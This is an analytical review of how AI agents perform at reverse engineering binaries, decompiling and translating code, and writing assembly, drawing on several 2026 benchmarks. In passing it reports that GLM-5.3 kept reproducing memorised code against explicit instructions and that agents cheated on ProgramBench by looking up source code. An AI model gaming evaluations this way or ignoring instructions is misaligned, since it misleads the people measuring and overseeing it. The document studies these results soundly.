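Astra failed 126 of its 1,048 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 88% chance of success, the chance of failing all four attempts at a binary would be 0.12⁴, or about 0.02%, and Astra would probably have solved all 262 binaries at least once. It never solved two of them, which suggests that failures cluster, and the full distribution shows this more clearly.

| Correct attempts out of four | Binaries expected if attempts were independent | Actual binaries |
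|---|---|---|
| 4 | 157 | 191 |
| 3 | 86 | 33 |
| 2 | 18 | 23 |
| 1 | 2 | 13 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 2 |

Astra solved some binaries every time and failed repeatedly on others, and both groups were larger than they would be if its attempts were independent. Games account for 81 of the 126 failures. Their Rust and Go versions account for 65, although they make up only 32 of the 262 binaries. Astra failed 30 times on malware, 14 times on network protocols, once on file formats and never on firmware.

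Within the hardest group, success was largely a matter of luck. Astra fully solved the Rust game in only 36% of attempts, but it solved 15 of the 16 builds at least once, so extra attempts helped a lot. They helped Mythos 5.1 very little, because it solved nearly every protocol and file-format binary on nearly every attempt but averaged only about 5% on the games and 8% on the malware. Its pass@4 is therefore only eight points above its pass@1.

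SRE-Bench's private grader identifies the successful attempts after the run, but an analyst with an unknown binary has no such grader. An analyst who picked one of Astra's four solutions at random would be right 88.0% of the time, and would reach 99.2% only by always recognising a correct one. The gap comes from 69 binaries for which Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions. Spence and colleagues suggest having the agent choose one of its four submissions before grading, but they haven't yet tested how well it would choose.

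Taking a majority vote would not help much. Correct solutions outnumbered incorrect ones on 224 binaries, tied with them on 23 and were outnumbered on 13. If the incorrect solutions all differed from each other, two correct ones could still be identified because they agree, but someone would first have to establish that two separately written programs do the same thing.

An agent can check its own work more easily on some tasks than on others. To test a decompressor, it can compress a file with the binary, decompress the result and compare it with the original. The hidden behaviours in the games produce no message, sound or counter when they occur, so an agent that has misunderstood a trigger may never notice. This could explain why Astra failed once on file formats and 81 times on games, although the games may simply be harder to understand.

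### What makes a binary hard

SRE-Bench compares builds of the same programs to find which properties make a binary difficult. Optimisation lowered Sol's average score by 0.08 points out of 6, and static linking lowered it by 0.04. Removing names lowered it by 0.48 points but cut weaker models' scores by 50% to 71%. GPT-5.5, for instance, fell from 2.53 to 1.14. In BinDeObfBench, whose programs were short exercises, names made almost no difference.

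Protection had the largest effect. Compared with the same build without it, protection cut Sol's average from 4.69 to 2.50 and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32, but Astra's fell by only 0.10. Cost per point was higher on protected binaries than on unprotected ones, by a factor of 1.5 for Astra, 3.4 for Sol and 35 for Grok 4.5, though Grok earned only two points across all the protected binaries.

Human analysts usually find optimised and statically linked code hard to read. Spence and colleagues therefore infer that current agents rely on names much more than on analysing instructions. Columbia University's DAPLab goes further in its summary of the August results, *SRE-Bench*, and suggests that agents rely on "pattern-matching over genuine semantic reasoning".

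One problem with this inference is that the agents rarely had to work from the instructions alone. According to Vals AI, disassembly and decompilation appear in nearly every run, regardless of score. A decompiler hides part of the difference between optimised and unoptimised code, so a model that reads its output can score about the same on both without being bad at analysing instructions. Every model also did slightly better on programs written in C, which suggests that the decompiler influenced the results, since the researchers note that it is tuned to produce C-like code.

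The other problem is that function names both suggest what a function does and help an agent choose which of many functions to open first. Without the names, an agent may understand each function as well as before and still run out of steps, or give up, before it finds the right one. Replacing the real names with misleading ones, or removing the names but pointing the agent to the right functions, would help separate difficulty understanding functions from difficulty finding them, but the benchmark's builds do neither.

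Vals AI lists Sol's scores on individual binaries, which allow a partial test of whether Sol relied on names because it couldn't follow the code. If so, optimisation should hurt it most on binaries without names. That didn't happen on the games, malware and protocols. Without names, Sol averaged 4.3 on unoptimised builds and 4.5 on optimised ones, and it fully solved all 16 unprotected protocol binaries that had no names.

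The compressors fit the researchers' explanation better. With names, Sol earned full marks on all four optimised builds of the Rust and Go compressors. Without names, it scored 3, 4, 0 and 4 on the optimised builds, against 6, 4, 4 and 4 on the unoptimised ones. A compressor performs a long series of exact calculations, so a small misreading anywhere can spoil the output. Names may help an agent recognise which standard method a step is based on. Each score comes from a single run, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

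Sol, then, seems to rely on names for some tasks but not for others. The large drop for weaker models shows that they need names, but not what they use them for. Astra can hardly depend on names, since every protected binary is stripped and it still averaged 5.73 in the public setting on those it didn't refuse.

The effect of protection also depends on the test conditions. In the public setting, Sol fully solved 45% of unprotected binaries outside the firmware domain and 14% of the protected ones that the grader could score, counting from Vals AI's list. In the unconstrained setting, its pass@1 was 64% without protection and averaged 47% with it, more than three times its public score on protected binaries. The step and time limits probably weren't the main reason for the difference, because Sol's public runs averaged 196 of the 500 permitted steps and 1.5 of the six permitted hours. The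 missing safeguards and any differences in the agent software could have contributed, but the researchers didn't vary these separately. A low score on protected binaries in the public setting is therefore weak evidence that a model can't analyse them.

### Programs that a model already knows

Recognising a program helps a model even if it remembers none of the code. For example, if the model knows that a binary contains a certain compression algorithm, it knows which steps to expect and in what order. This is contamination in a loose sense, because the model may not have seen the test's answer or even the exact program.

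Spence and colleagues tested the effect with three compressors: a private program of about 1,100 lines, SRE-Bench's own compressor, and a version of gzip with about 200 lines changed. Gzip is found on almost every Linux system. Sol and GPT-5.5 each worked on eight unprotected builds of all three.

| Program | Model | Fully solved | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small private compressor | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 minutes |
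| | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 minutes |
| Modified gzip | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 minutes |
| | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 minutes |
| SRE-Bench's compressor | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 minutes |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 minutes |

The result for the small compressor shows that a program isn't hard merely because it is new. The researchers say that gzip, a real program, was about as easy as a toy program because it is so well known. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of familiarity from that of complexity. Gzip uses one well-known compression method. SRE-Bench's compressor combines modified versions of six algorithms with error correction and optional encryption, so it would probably take longer to analyse even if its source code were public. A cleaner comparison would use a private program as complex as gzip but with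 an unfamiliar design.

GPT-5.5's three full solutions are also odd, because on Vals AI's leaderboard it fully solved none of the 64 compressor binaries in the main test. The experiment must have used separate runs, perhaps under different conditions, so its figures for GPT-5.5 are best compared only with each other.

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, found more direct evidence that models use remembered code. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* reports that code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The reconstructed code gave the model an early clue in some runs and supported a finding it had already made in others. Irregular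 had seen the same behaviour in closed models.

A model that remembers the original code can look for differences between it and the altered version without understanding why the altered line is dangerous. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this. In separate runs, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model still repeatedly reproduced it word for word and used it to reach correct answers.

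Irregular's test used source code. With a binary, a model first has to recognise the program in compiled form, which is harder, especially without names. The 80% figure also covers only successful runs and doesn't show how many would have failed without the remembered code. Still, Irregular's test and the gzip result together give good reason to distrust scores on binaries built from famous open-source projects, such as those in BinMetric.

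A model's memory of public code is useful to an attacker because many commercial products contain open-source libraries, and a model that recognises one can concentrate on the rest of the program. A contaminated benchmark may therefore predict quite well how well a model can attack software built from public code. It predicts much less about private protocols and custom firmware, for which SRE-Bench is the better guide.

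### Smaller benchmarks, and how far the results reach

Three other benchmarks from 2026 test agents on reverse engineering much smaller programs. CREBench has 432 binaries built from 48 programs that use cryptography and average 526 lines. According to Spence and colleagues, 39 of those programs are lightly modified open-source code. They describe AgentRE-Bench as 13 newly written programs averaging 64 lines. These descriptions come from a team that built a rival benchmark, although program sizes are easy to check.

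The third, *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026), shows how much program size matters. It gave agents small programs that accept or reject an input, such as a serial number, and asked for either an input the program would accept or a key generator that produces such inputs. The agents had five minutes and three submissions for each of 12 newly generated tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 11, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, solved five. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.5 fully solved 3.8% of binaries, even though it had up to six hours for each. The programs in CrackMeBench average 36 lines, and an agent can test each answer by running the program, so a high score mainly shows that a model can work through one short check.

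Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 has strong technical ability in reverse engineering and did best on the bounded tasks in the company's tests. But on SRE-Bench, it didn't fully solve any of the binaries and scored zero on 83% of them.

People face the same difference in scale. *Humans vs. Machines* (October 2026) compared them with agents on two compact binaries. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 scored within one point of the best human result on both, while the other six agents were much less consistent. The strong agents kept fetching new code from across the binary, whereas people went back to code they had already inspected and refined their understanding of it.

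That approach works as long as the relevant code fits in the model's context, the amount of text it can consider at once. The same study decompiled 4,000 real binaries and found that between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the group, exceeded a million tokens (word fragments). Disassembly took about twice as much space as decompiled code. An agent doesn't have to load the whole program, but with a larger program it has to leave more out and remember what it has already seen.

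SRE-Bench doesn't test that range. Its largest program has about 29,000 lines, while a browser or an operating-system kernel has millions. Astra's near-perfect pass@4 is therefore weak evidence of how well it would navigate those.

The benchmark also has limited variety. Most of its 262 binaries are different builds of the same 16 programs, which come from only four domains. The four versions of the game behave identically, for example, so a model that struggles with one hidden behaviour may lose points on all 64 game binaries. The firmware results come from just six binaries. The protection software works only on x86-64 Linux programs, so the findings about protection may not apply to ARM or RISC-V.

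Two of the paper's 12 authors work at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, the companies whose models lead the results. Grading is automatic, which leaves little room for favouritism, and the public runs use the same tools and limits for every model. The unconstrained results are harder to check because they come from inside the two companies, and only people with access to the unconstrained models and the private binaries can repeat them.

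## Turning binaries into source code or into code for another processor

SRE-Bench tested whether an agent understood a program well enough to write a tool that works with it. Converting a program is harder in one respect, because the result should behave like the original on every input. An analyst may convert machine code into C to read it, to search it with tools that need source code, or to change it and recompile it. Converting it into another processor's instructions lets old software run on a new chip. In both cases, an incorrect conversion can look clean and run without errors.

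### What counts as a correct conversion

The weakest measure is the textual similarity between the converted code and the original source, which, as with BinMetric, can give a wrong answer a higher score than a correct one. A stricter measure is recompilability, which *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) defines as whether a standard compiler accepts the code without manual repair. Code that compiles may still do the wrong thing, so researchers also run it on test inputs. *Binary Decompilation LLM with Feedback-Driven Multi-Turn Refinement* (2026) calls the share of conversions that produce the expected outputs the re-executability rate.

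A conversion can pass its tests and still be wrong. ExeBench, a widely used collection of C functions, includes one called `decode6`, which turns an index into coordinates on a grid. The grid consists of bands six columns wide, with a narrower band at the end, so the function has to check whether the index has reached the last band. Here is that check in simplified form, next to the version that LLM4Decompile, a language model trained for decompilation, produced:

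```c
if (n / band >= last)     // original
if (n >= last * band)     // decompiled
```

For positive whole numbers, the two are the same in ordinary algebra. But a signed 64-bit number can't exceed about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. If `n` is 0, `last` is 1,666,666,666 and `band` is 6,000,000,000, the product is about 10¹⁹, which typically wraps around to about −8.4 × 10¹⁸. Zero is greater than that, so the decompiled function puts the first index in the last band. It returns a vertical coordinate of about −2 × 10¹⁸, when the right answer is about a billion.

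ExeBench has ten tests for `decode6`, none with an argument above 124, and LLM4Decompile's version passes them all. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* ran that version on 100 new inputs, and it matched the original on only 66. A second model, SK2Decompile, produced a version that also passes the ten tests but has a different mistake. It uses one variable for both the normal band width and the width of the last band, so it fails for an index of 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high. The tests miss this error, even though it occurs with small numbers, because none of them reaches the last band.

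The new inputs came from a fuzzer, a program that generates inputs automatically and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. Across several collections of functions and eight decompilation systems, 4.9% of the 12,133 conversions that had passed every supplied test behaved differently from the original on at least one generated input. A better fuzzer would probably find more, but no fuzzer could try every input to `decode6`, which takes three 64-bit numbers with about 6 × 10⁵⁷ possible combinations.

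A proof of formal equivalence shows that two programs give the same result on every valid input. One method treats the inputs as unknowns and has a solver search for values that make the outputs differ. For the two checks above, it would find an overflow like the one described. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the programs are equivalent. For a function with a single 32-bit input, testing all 4.3 billion values can also prove equivalence. Loops, shared memory and program size soon make such proofs impractical, and no method can decide equivalence for all programs. None of the results below comes with a proof, so a pass means only that nobody has found a difference yet.

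### Decompiling single functions

*Asm2SrcEval* (Hamedi, Jelodar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five small models could turn about 700 samples of assembly, some of it from malware, into C++. It evaluated the results only by comparing their text with source code that experts had verified.

| Model | Parameters | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
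| Qwen2.5-Coder | 1.5 billion | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 3.8 billion | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

BLEU counts short runs of words that both texts share, ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence they have in common, and METEOR also accepts related words. BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. Identical texts score 1 or very close to it. In the study's figures, the two smallest models, both trained mainly on code, take the top two places on all four measures, although Hamedi and colleagues write in their discussion that the two largest did best. They didn't compile or run any of the output, so the scores don't show whether any of the conversions worked.

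In October 2026, *ExeBench-FHD* (Ashok, Divakaran and Balachandran, 2026) tested a much stronger model, the frontier commercial model GPT 6 Sol, on functions from ExeBench and ran its output. The model had one attempt at each function and no tools. The compiler had optimised the functions at a level common in released software. The table covers the 1,605 functions that the researchers could test on all four processor types.

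| Processor type | Compiles | Passes tests | Passes tests with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | 89.5% | 81.9% | 86.2% |
| 32-bit x86 | 86.9% | 76.0% | 78.9% |
| 64-bit ARM | 88.2% | 75.3% | 78.5% |
| 32-bit ARM | 82.1% | 75.9% | 77.3% |

For the first two columns, the model's input was only the function's assembly. For the last, the input also included the constants that the function reads from elsewhere in the binary and an example call to the function. One function subtracts 1.5 from one number and adds 1.5 to another. Its assembly contains only the address where 1.5 is stored, and the model produced 1.0 instead. When the input included the stored bytes, the model got the function right.

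The example call helps the model recover the order of parameters. On x86-64, whole numbers arrive in one set of registers and floating-point numbers in another, so `f(int, float)` and `f(float, int)` can compile to identical code, and the order the programmer wrote can be found only from a caller. On functions that take both kinds of number, context raised the pass rate by 17.0 percentage points on x86-64 and 19.1 on 64-bit ARM. The gain was 9.8 points on 32-bit x86, which passes all arguments in order on the stack, a region of memory for temporary data. A real binary contains the constants and usually the callers, so the scores without context understate what a model could do with the whole file.

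Even with context, about one in seven x86-64 functions failed, and the test is fairly easy. In the full test set, 27% of the functions have a body of at most two lines or a single return statement. All the test functions come from public GitHub code, which the model may have seen in training. The evaluation also relies on ExeBench's tests, which missed both errors in `decode6`.

GPT 6 Sol, unlike the models in the earlier comparisons of processors, read the instructions themselves. It scored 6.6 points lower on 64-bit ARM than on x86-64 without context and 7.7 points lower with it. Unfamiliarity with ARM isn't the only possible reason, since the model did about as badly on 32-bit x86. *SoK* tested decompilation methods on nine architectures and found them weaker on Thumb-2, the compact instruction encoding that many small Arm devices use, and weaker still on programs in languages other than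 C. Both findings suggest that scores on C functions for x86-64 overstate performance on firmware.

The worst decompilation error for someone looking for a flaw is one that removes the flaw from the output. For example, a model might decompile the faulty table lookup from the first section but declare `i` as unsigned, because indexes usually are. The decompiled function would then be safe even though the original is unsafe.

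*When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* shows that code from an LLM decompiler can compile but behave differently from the original. The study decompiled and recompiled 287 functions with publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, then ran them on inputs known to crash the originals. LLM4Decompile, which rewrites Ghidra's output, got 183 functions to compile, compared with 85 for Ghidra alone, but 25 of the 183 no longer crashed. With GLM-5.2, which worked directly from assembly, 11 of 66 no longer crashed. Every function that compiled from Ghidra's own output still crashed.

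Ghidra's code often fails to compile because it contains placeholders, which a model replaces with plausible types and constants. On 291 ordinary library functions, LLM4Decompile raised the share that compiled from 75% to 90%, but the share that behaved correctly on every generated input fell from 74% to 62%. Across all the systems, compiled functions containing an invented type, data field or function call diverged from the original 53% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. This doesn't prove that the inventions caused the divergences, because models may both invent more and make more errors on harder functions.

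The results also suggest using such a model only where Ghidra's output fails to compile, since nearly all the Ghidra output that compiled unchanged behaved correctly. This would have produced correct code for about 87% of the functions, more than either tool managed alone. LLM4Decompile got 42 functions right that Ghidra got wrong, but got 77 wrong that Ghidra got right. It is a specialised model from 2024, and stronger models may invent less.

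In September 2026, RevEng.AI, a company that sells binary analysis, said its new specialised models recover source code with 94% accuracy on HumanEval, compared with 48% for Anthropic's Fable and 45% for GPT-5.5. The figures for its rivals look low, because GLM-5.2, which did worse than GPT-5.5 on SRE-Bench, passed the supplied tests on 72% of the problems in a C version of HumanEval when working directly from assembly. RevEng.AI may have used different settings or a stricter definition of accuracy. HumanEval's 164 short problems have also been public since 2021, and the company trained its models on code and binaries from across the internet, so the models may have seen the problems in training.

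### Rebuilding whole programs

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can re-create 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. An agent gets the compiled program and its documentation and has to write source code, in any language, that behaves the same way. It can run the program but can't read its bytes, so the benchmark measures how well an agent can re-create a program from its documentation and observed behavior. It doesn't test the reading of machine code, although the task instructions, reprinted in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), call the task reverse engineering.

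None of the nine models fully reproduced any program, which requires passing every hidden test. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. The median program has 770 tests, and an agent with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each one would pass them all less than half the time, so an agent could pass many tests and still score zero. Agents also tended to stop early. They submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs, and GPT 5.4 typically issued only 17 commands. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5, so the scores are probably out of date.

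In another test, Yang and colleagues required the agents to use a different programming language from the original, to make it harder to copy source code from memory. The scores of the two Claude Opus models fell, but those of all three GPT models rose, so it's unclear how much the models relied on memory. When the agents had internet access, a panel of models judged that three of the four tested had cheated on 20% to 36% of the programs, mostly by looking up the source code, although the judges often disagreed.

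According to Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, the security company Intezer used AI agents to rebuild a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that gives attackers access to infected computers. Intezer let the agents read the binary. GPT-5.6 Sol directed the work, and Kimi K3 filled three supporting roles. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of source code, which compiled into a file much like the original.

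| | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Size in bytes | 291,840 | 296,960 |
| Functions | 1,041 | 1,072 |
| Functions with a match in the other file | 1,034 | 1,034 |

BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of binaries, measured the similarity at 92.8%. The number of matches is less impressive than it looks. If the agents had written all 1,072 functions, each would average fewer than three lines, so most of the functions in both files are probably support code that the compiler adds automatically. If Intezer used a similar compiler to the malware's developers, that code would match regardless of what the agents wrote.

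Binaries with similar structures can also behave differently. BinDiff mostly compares how blocks of code connect and which functions call which, and Intezer's researchers themselves called its score "a statement about shape". Replacing a `jg` with a `ja` changes neither of these things, and nor does a wrong constant in an encryption routine. Binaries that behave the same can also have very different structures, for example when the same source is compiled with and without optimisation.

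They therefore checked behaviour separately. Their system used Binary Ninja, another decompiler, to translate each rebuilt function and its original into a readable intermediate form, then compared the two. This could expose a wrong comparison or constant that BinDiff ignores. But the check doesn't run the code, so it depends on the translation being accurate and on the system detecting every difference that matters. Help Net Security gives no score for this check.

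Intezer also rebuilt Slack, a messaging app, and Finder, the file manager on Apple's computers. The rebuilt Slack ran well enough for the team to add text autocompletion. However, the agents had only Slack's client, the part that runs on the user's computer, so they wrote a replacement server based on the real server's documentation and its traffic with the app. The rebuilt system may therefore differ from Slack in anything those sources didn't cover. The agents also worked from Slack's minified client code, which has shortened names and no spacing but is still easier to read than machine code. The rebuilt Finder didn't fully handle online-only files, sync status or actions that depend on other parts of macOS. Intezer didn't publish how long any of the rebuilds took or what they cost.

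### Translating between processors

A model that translates assembly directly for another processor has to choose the new instructions itself, a job a compiler can do if the model decompiles the program into C instead. *From CISC to RISC* (2024) trains language models to translate x86 assembly into ARM assembly. The model writes the ARM code piece by piece, basing each piece on the x86 code and what it has written so far. If it picks the wrong register for a variable early on, later instructions may build on the mistake.

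*Guaranteed Guess* (Heakl, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) combines such a model with software tests. On Apple's ARM computers, the translated programs ran 1.73 times as fast as under Rosetta 2, Apple's own translator for x86 programs, with 1.47 times the energy efficiency. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because Rosetta 2 has to handle any program a user opens, without a set of tests for each. The guarantee in the title covers only the behavior that the tests check.

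Flags are one source of errors. One example is the inverted carry flag from the first section. Another arises when a program adds two 128-bit numbers on a 64-bit processor, by adding the lower halves and then the upper halves plus any carry.

| Step | x86-64 | AArch64 | RISC-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the lower halves | `add rax, rcx` | `adds x0, x0, x2` | `add a0, a0, a2` |
| Find the carry | automatic | automatic | `sltu t0, a0, a2` |
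| Add the upper halves | `adc rdx, rbx` | `adc x1, x1, x3` | `add a1, a1, a3` |
| Add the carry | included | included | `add a1, a1, t0` |

On x86-64, `add` always updates the flags, but on AArch64 only `adds` does, so a translation that keeps `add` leaves the carry flag unchanged. If that flag is 0, the result is still correct for small numbers, whose lower halves never produce a carry. RISC-V has no flags, so the program must compute the carry by checking whether the sum is smaller than one of the numbers it added. That comparison must be unsigned, because code that uses the signed version, `slt`, fails, though only on some inputs.

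The number of registers causes a different problem. Traditional x86-64 has 16 general-purpose registers, while AArch64 has 31 and RISC-V has 31 plus one that always holds zero. A translation to x86-64 may therefore have to move values between registers and memory and track where each one is. Translating in the other direction leaves registers to spare, but the rules for function calls still differ. Ashok and colleagues explain that x86-64 programs on Linux pass the first six integer arguments in registers, while 64-bit ARM programs pass eight. A function with seven such arguments reads the last one from the stack on x86-64. If the ARM translation does the same, it reads unrelated data, because its caller has put the argument in a register.

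Differences in memory ordering are harder to see. Suppose one processor core writes a message to memory and then sets a marker to show that the message is ready. A second core waits for the marker and then reads the message.

```
x86-64                          AArch64, translated literally
mov dword ptr [rdi], 42         mov w2, #42
                                str w2, [x0]      // message
mov dword ptr [rsi], 1          mov w3, #1
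                                str w3, [x1]      // marker
```

On x86-64, other cores see a program's ordinary writes in the order it made them. ARM and RISC-V don't guarantee this. If one core writes a message and then sets a marker to show that the message is ready, another core may see the marker first and read old data. The correct ARM version writes the marker with `stlr` instead of `str`, which makes earlier writes visible first, and the second core needs a matching load instruction. On RISC-V, the program can use `fence` instructions. The x86 code doesn't show which writes need this protection, because x86-64 keeps all ordinary writes in order. The translator has to work out that two cores share the data, or protect every access and slow the program down. A test that runs one function on one core can't reveal the mistake, and a test with two cores may pass thousands of times before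 the writes arrive in the wrong order.

Translating through C avoids most of the trouble with flags and registers because the compiler handles them. But it doesn't restore the memory ordering. If the decompiled code declares the marker as an ordinary variable, nothing requires the compiler to use `stlr`.

Accuracy also tends to fall as programs get longer, although the evidence is indirect and comes from decompilation. Errors add up across functions as they do across instructions in a trace. At GPT 6 Sol's rate of about 82% on x86-64, a ten-function program would be entirely correct only 14% of the time if errors were independent. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* found that LLM4Decompile converted 62% of ordinary functions correctly but only 38% of vulnerable ones, which were about twice as long (a median of 47 lines, compared with 23). Length can't explain the whole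 drop, because Ghidra's share fell further, from 74% to 27%. The vulnerable functions rely heavily on project-specific data types, which makes them hard to recompile at any length.

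## Writing correct assembly and C

A model that writes new code from a description, unlike one that converts an existing program, has to choose the method as well as the instructions. BinMetric tested twelve models on this, all from 2023 or early 2024, and fewer than 1% of their assembly programs worked. The models had one attempt at each program and couldn't run anything. By early 2026, a group of agents that could compile and test their work had written a C compiler that produces assembly for x86, ARM and RISC-V.

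Newer models and feedback each account for part of the improvement. But feedback only helps with errors it reveals, and ordinary tests of C code miss many of the errors that attackers exploit.

### Programming an unfamiliar processor

Public code contains plenty of x86 assembly for a model to imitate. *ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) tests how models manage with far fewer examples, using five puzzle games in which the player programs an imaginary machine. Fourteen open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, received a description of each machine's instructions and 92 tasks in total. They had up to five attempts at each task, and after a failure they received an error message or a comparison of the expected and actual output.

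| Game | Machine | Tasks | First attempts that don't parse | Solved at first attempt | Solved within five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIC-1 | One instruction | 31 | 88.7% | 2.3% | 7.8% |
| Human Resource Machine | One register, 11 instructions | 36 | 72.2% | 15.1% | 30.6% |
| TIS-100 | Twelve small processors in parallel | 7 | 48.1% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| MHRD | Circuits made from one kind of logic gate | 8 | 41.0% | 31.3% | 58.9% |
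| BOX-256 | Draws pictures in its own memory | 10 | 81.4% | 0% | 0% |

SIC-1's only instruction is "subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero". `subleq A, B, C` subtracts the number stored at B from the number stored at A, leaves the result at A, and jumps to C if the result is zero or negative. If the programmer leaves out C, the machine always continues with the next instruction. It has no instruction for adding, but subtracting a negative number has the same effect, so 3 + 4 becomes 0 − (0 − 3 − 4). With 3 stored at `a` and 4 at `b`, the program looks like this:

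| Instruction | Value at `tmp` | Value at `sum` |
|---|---|---|
| `subleq tmp, tmp` | 0 | unknown |
| `subleq sum, sum` | 0 | 0 |
| `subleq tmp, a` | −3 | 0 |
| `subleq tmp, b` | −7 | 0 |
| `subleq sum, tmp` | −7 | 7 |

Zero minus zero is always zero, so the same instruction can also jump unconditionally. Multiplication takes a loop of additions. The hardest tasks require writing a SIC-1 program that reads and runs other SIC-1 programs.

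The models' instructions included recipes for addition, copying a value and jumping, so the models didn't have to work out addition themselves. The instructions for MHRD explain how to build NOT, AND, OR and XOR circuits, which are four of the game's eight tasks. This may be one reason the models did best on MHRD.

Gemma-4 31B, the best model, solved 56 of the 92 tasks. The next best solved 29, and nine of the 14 models solved less than a quarter. Gemma's total includes 13 SIC-1 tasks, which looks lucky because it solved an average of only 2.7 in three repeat runs. Using the averages from the repeat runs, its total would be about 45.

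On SIC-1, 88.71% of first attempts didn't parse, meaning the assembler couldn't read them as programs. A parsing failure doesn't always show that the model misunderstood the notation. In one attempt at BOX-256, Gemma put its reasoning where the program should have been, and the parser stopped at the first line. Pola and colleagues also limited each answer to 4,096 tokens, and a model that reasons at length can use them up before it starts writing code. Phi-4-Reasoning solved none of the 36 Human Resource Machine tasks on the first attempt but solved 20 within five attempts. A model that couldn't program the machine would be unlikely to improve that much after a few error messages, so its first answers probably had the wrong format.

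Across all models and tasks, retries with feedback raised the number of solutions from 127 to 268, out of a possible 1,288. The benchmark has no comparison with five independent attempts without feedback, so some of the gain may come from having more chances. Models that reason before they answer solved 31.9% of tasks within five attempts, compared with 13.4% for models specialised in code and 9.8% for general-purpose models, although the groups also differ in size and training.

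The researchers also had GPT-5.5 score each model's plan and implementation separately from 0 to 3. On SIC-1, plans averaged 1.71 and implementations 0.77. On BOX-256, the averages were 1.44 and 0.48, while on MHRD they were almost equal, at 2.60 and 2.54. This suggests that the models often had a reasonable idea but failed to express it in the machine's language. However, a program that doesn't parse automatically gets 0 for implementation, so parse errors account for part of the gap.

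ISA-Bench tested no frontier models, so its results don't show how well one would do. SRE-Bench offers limited evidence, because some of its protected binaries run their logic as bytecode for a custom interpreter, which is in effect an unfamiliar instruction set. GPT-6 Astra solved most of the protected binaries it attempted, but it only had to understand such code, not write it.

### A compiler written by agents

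Writing a compiler tests a model's knowledge of an instruction set more broadly than writing any single assembly program, because a compiler has to choose correct instructions and registers for every valid C program and follow each processor's rules for function calls. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in two weeks, working in parallel on the same code without internet access.

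The compiler is about 100,000 lines of Rust. The agents wrote it in nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 and generated 140 million tokens. That is about 1,400 tokens per line of the finished compiler, so the great majority of the agents' output was reasoning, commands and discarded code.

According to Carlini, the compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V. It also compiles SQLite, FFmpeg, PostgreSQL and Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a difficult one from GCC. Earlier versions of Opus 4 could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large project.

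The agents' compiler still relied on GCC for some steps. An x86 computer starts up in an old 16-bit mode, so Linux for x86 includes some 16-bit code. The agents' compiler could produce correct code for this mode, but the output was over 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The agents had also begun to write an assembler and linker, but both still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration.

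GCC also helped to find errors. At first each agent worked on a different failing test, but the kernel is one huge program, so all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel ran, the new compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If it didn't, the test moved some of those files back to GCC and tried again to narrow down the bug's location. Halving the number of suspect files each time would find a single bad file among 3,000 in 12 rounds. Some bugs took further work to find because they appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together.

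Even with this help, the agents eventually reached a limit where new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. Carlini writes that he tried hard to remove several of the remaining weaknesses but only partly succeeded.

### What outsiders found

Speed was the weakness that attracted the most attention. Carlini reports that the compiler's output with all optimisations on is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations off. The blog post *CCC vs GCC* (harshanu.space, 2026) measured the difference on SQLite. The unoptimised GCC build ran 42 database operations in 10.3 seconds. The build from the agents' compiler returned the same results but took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long.

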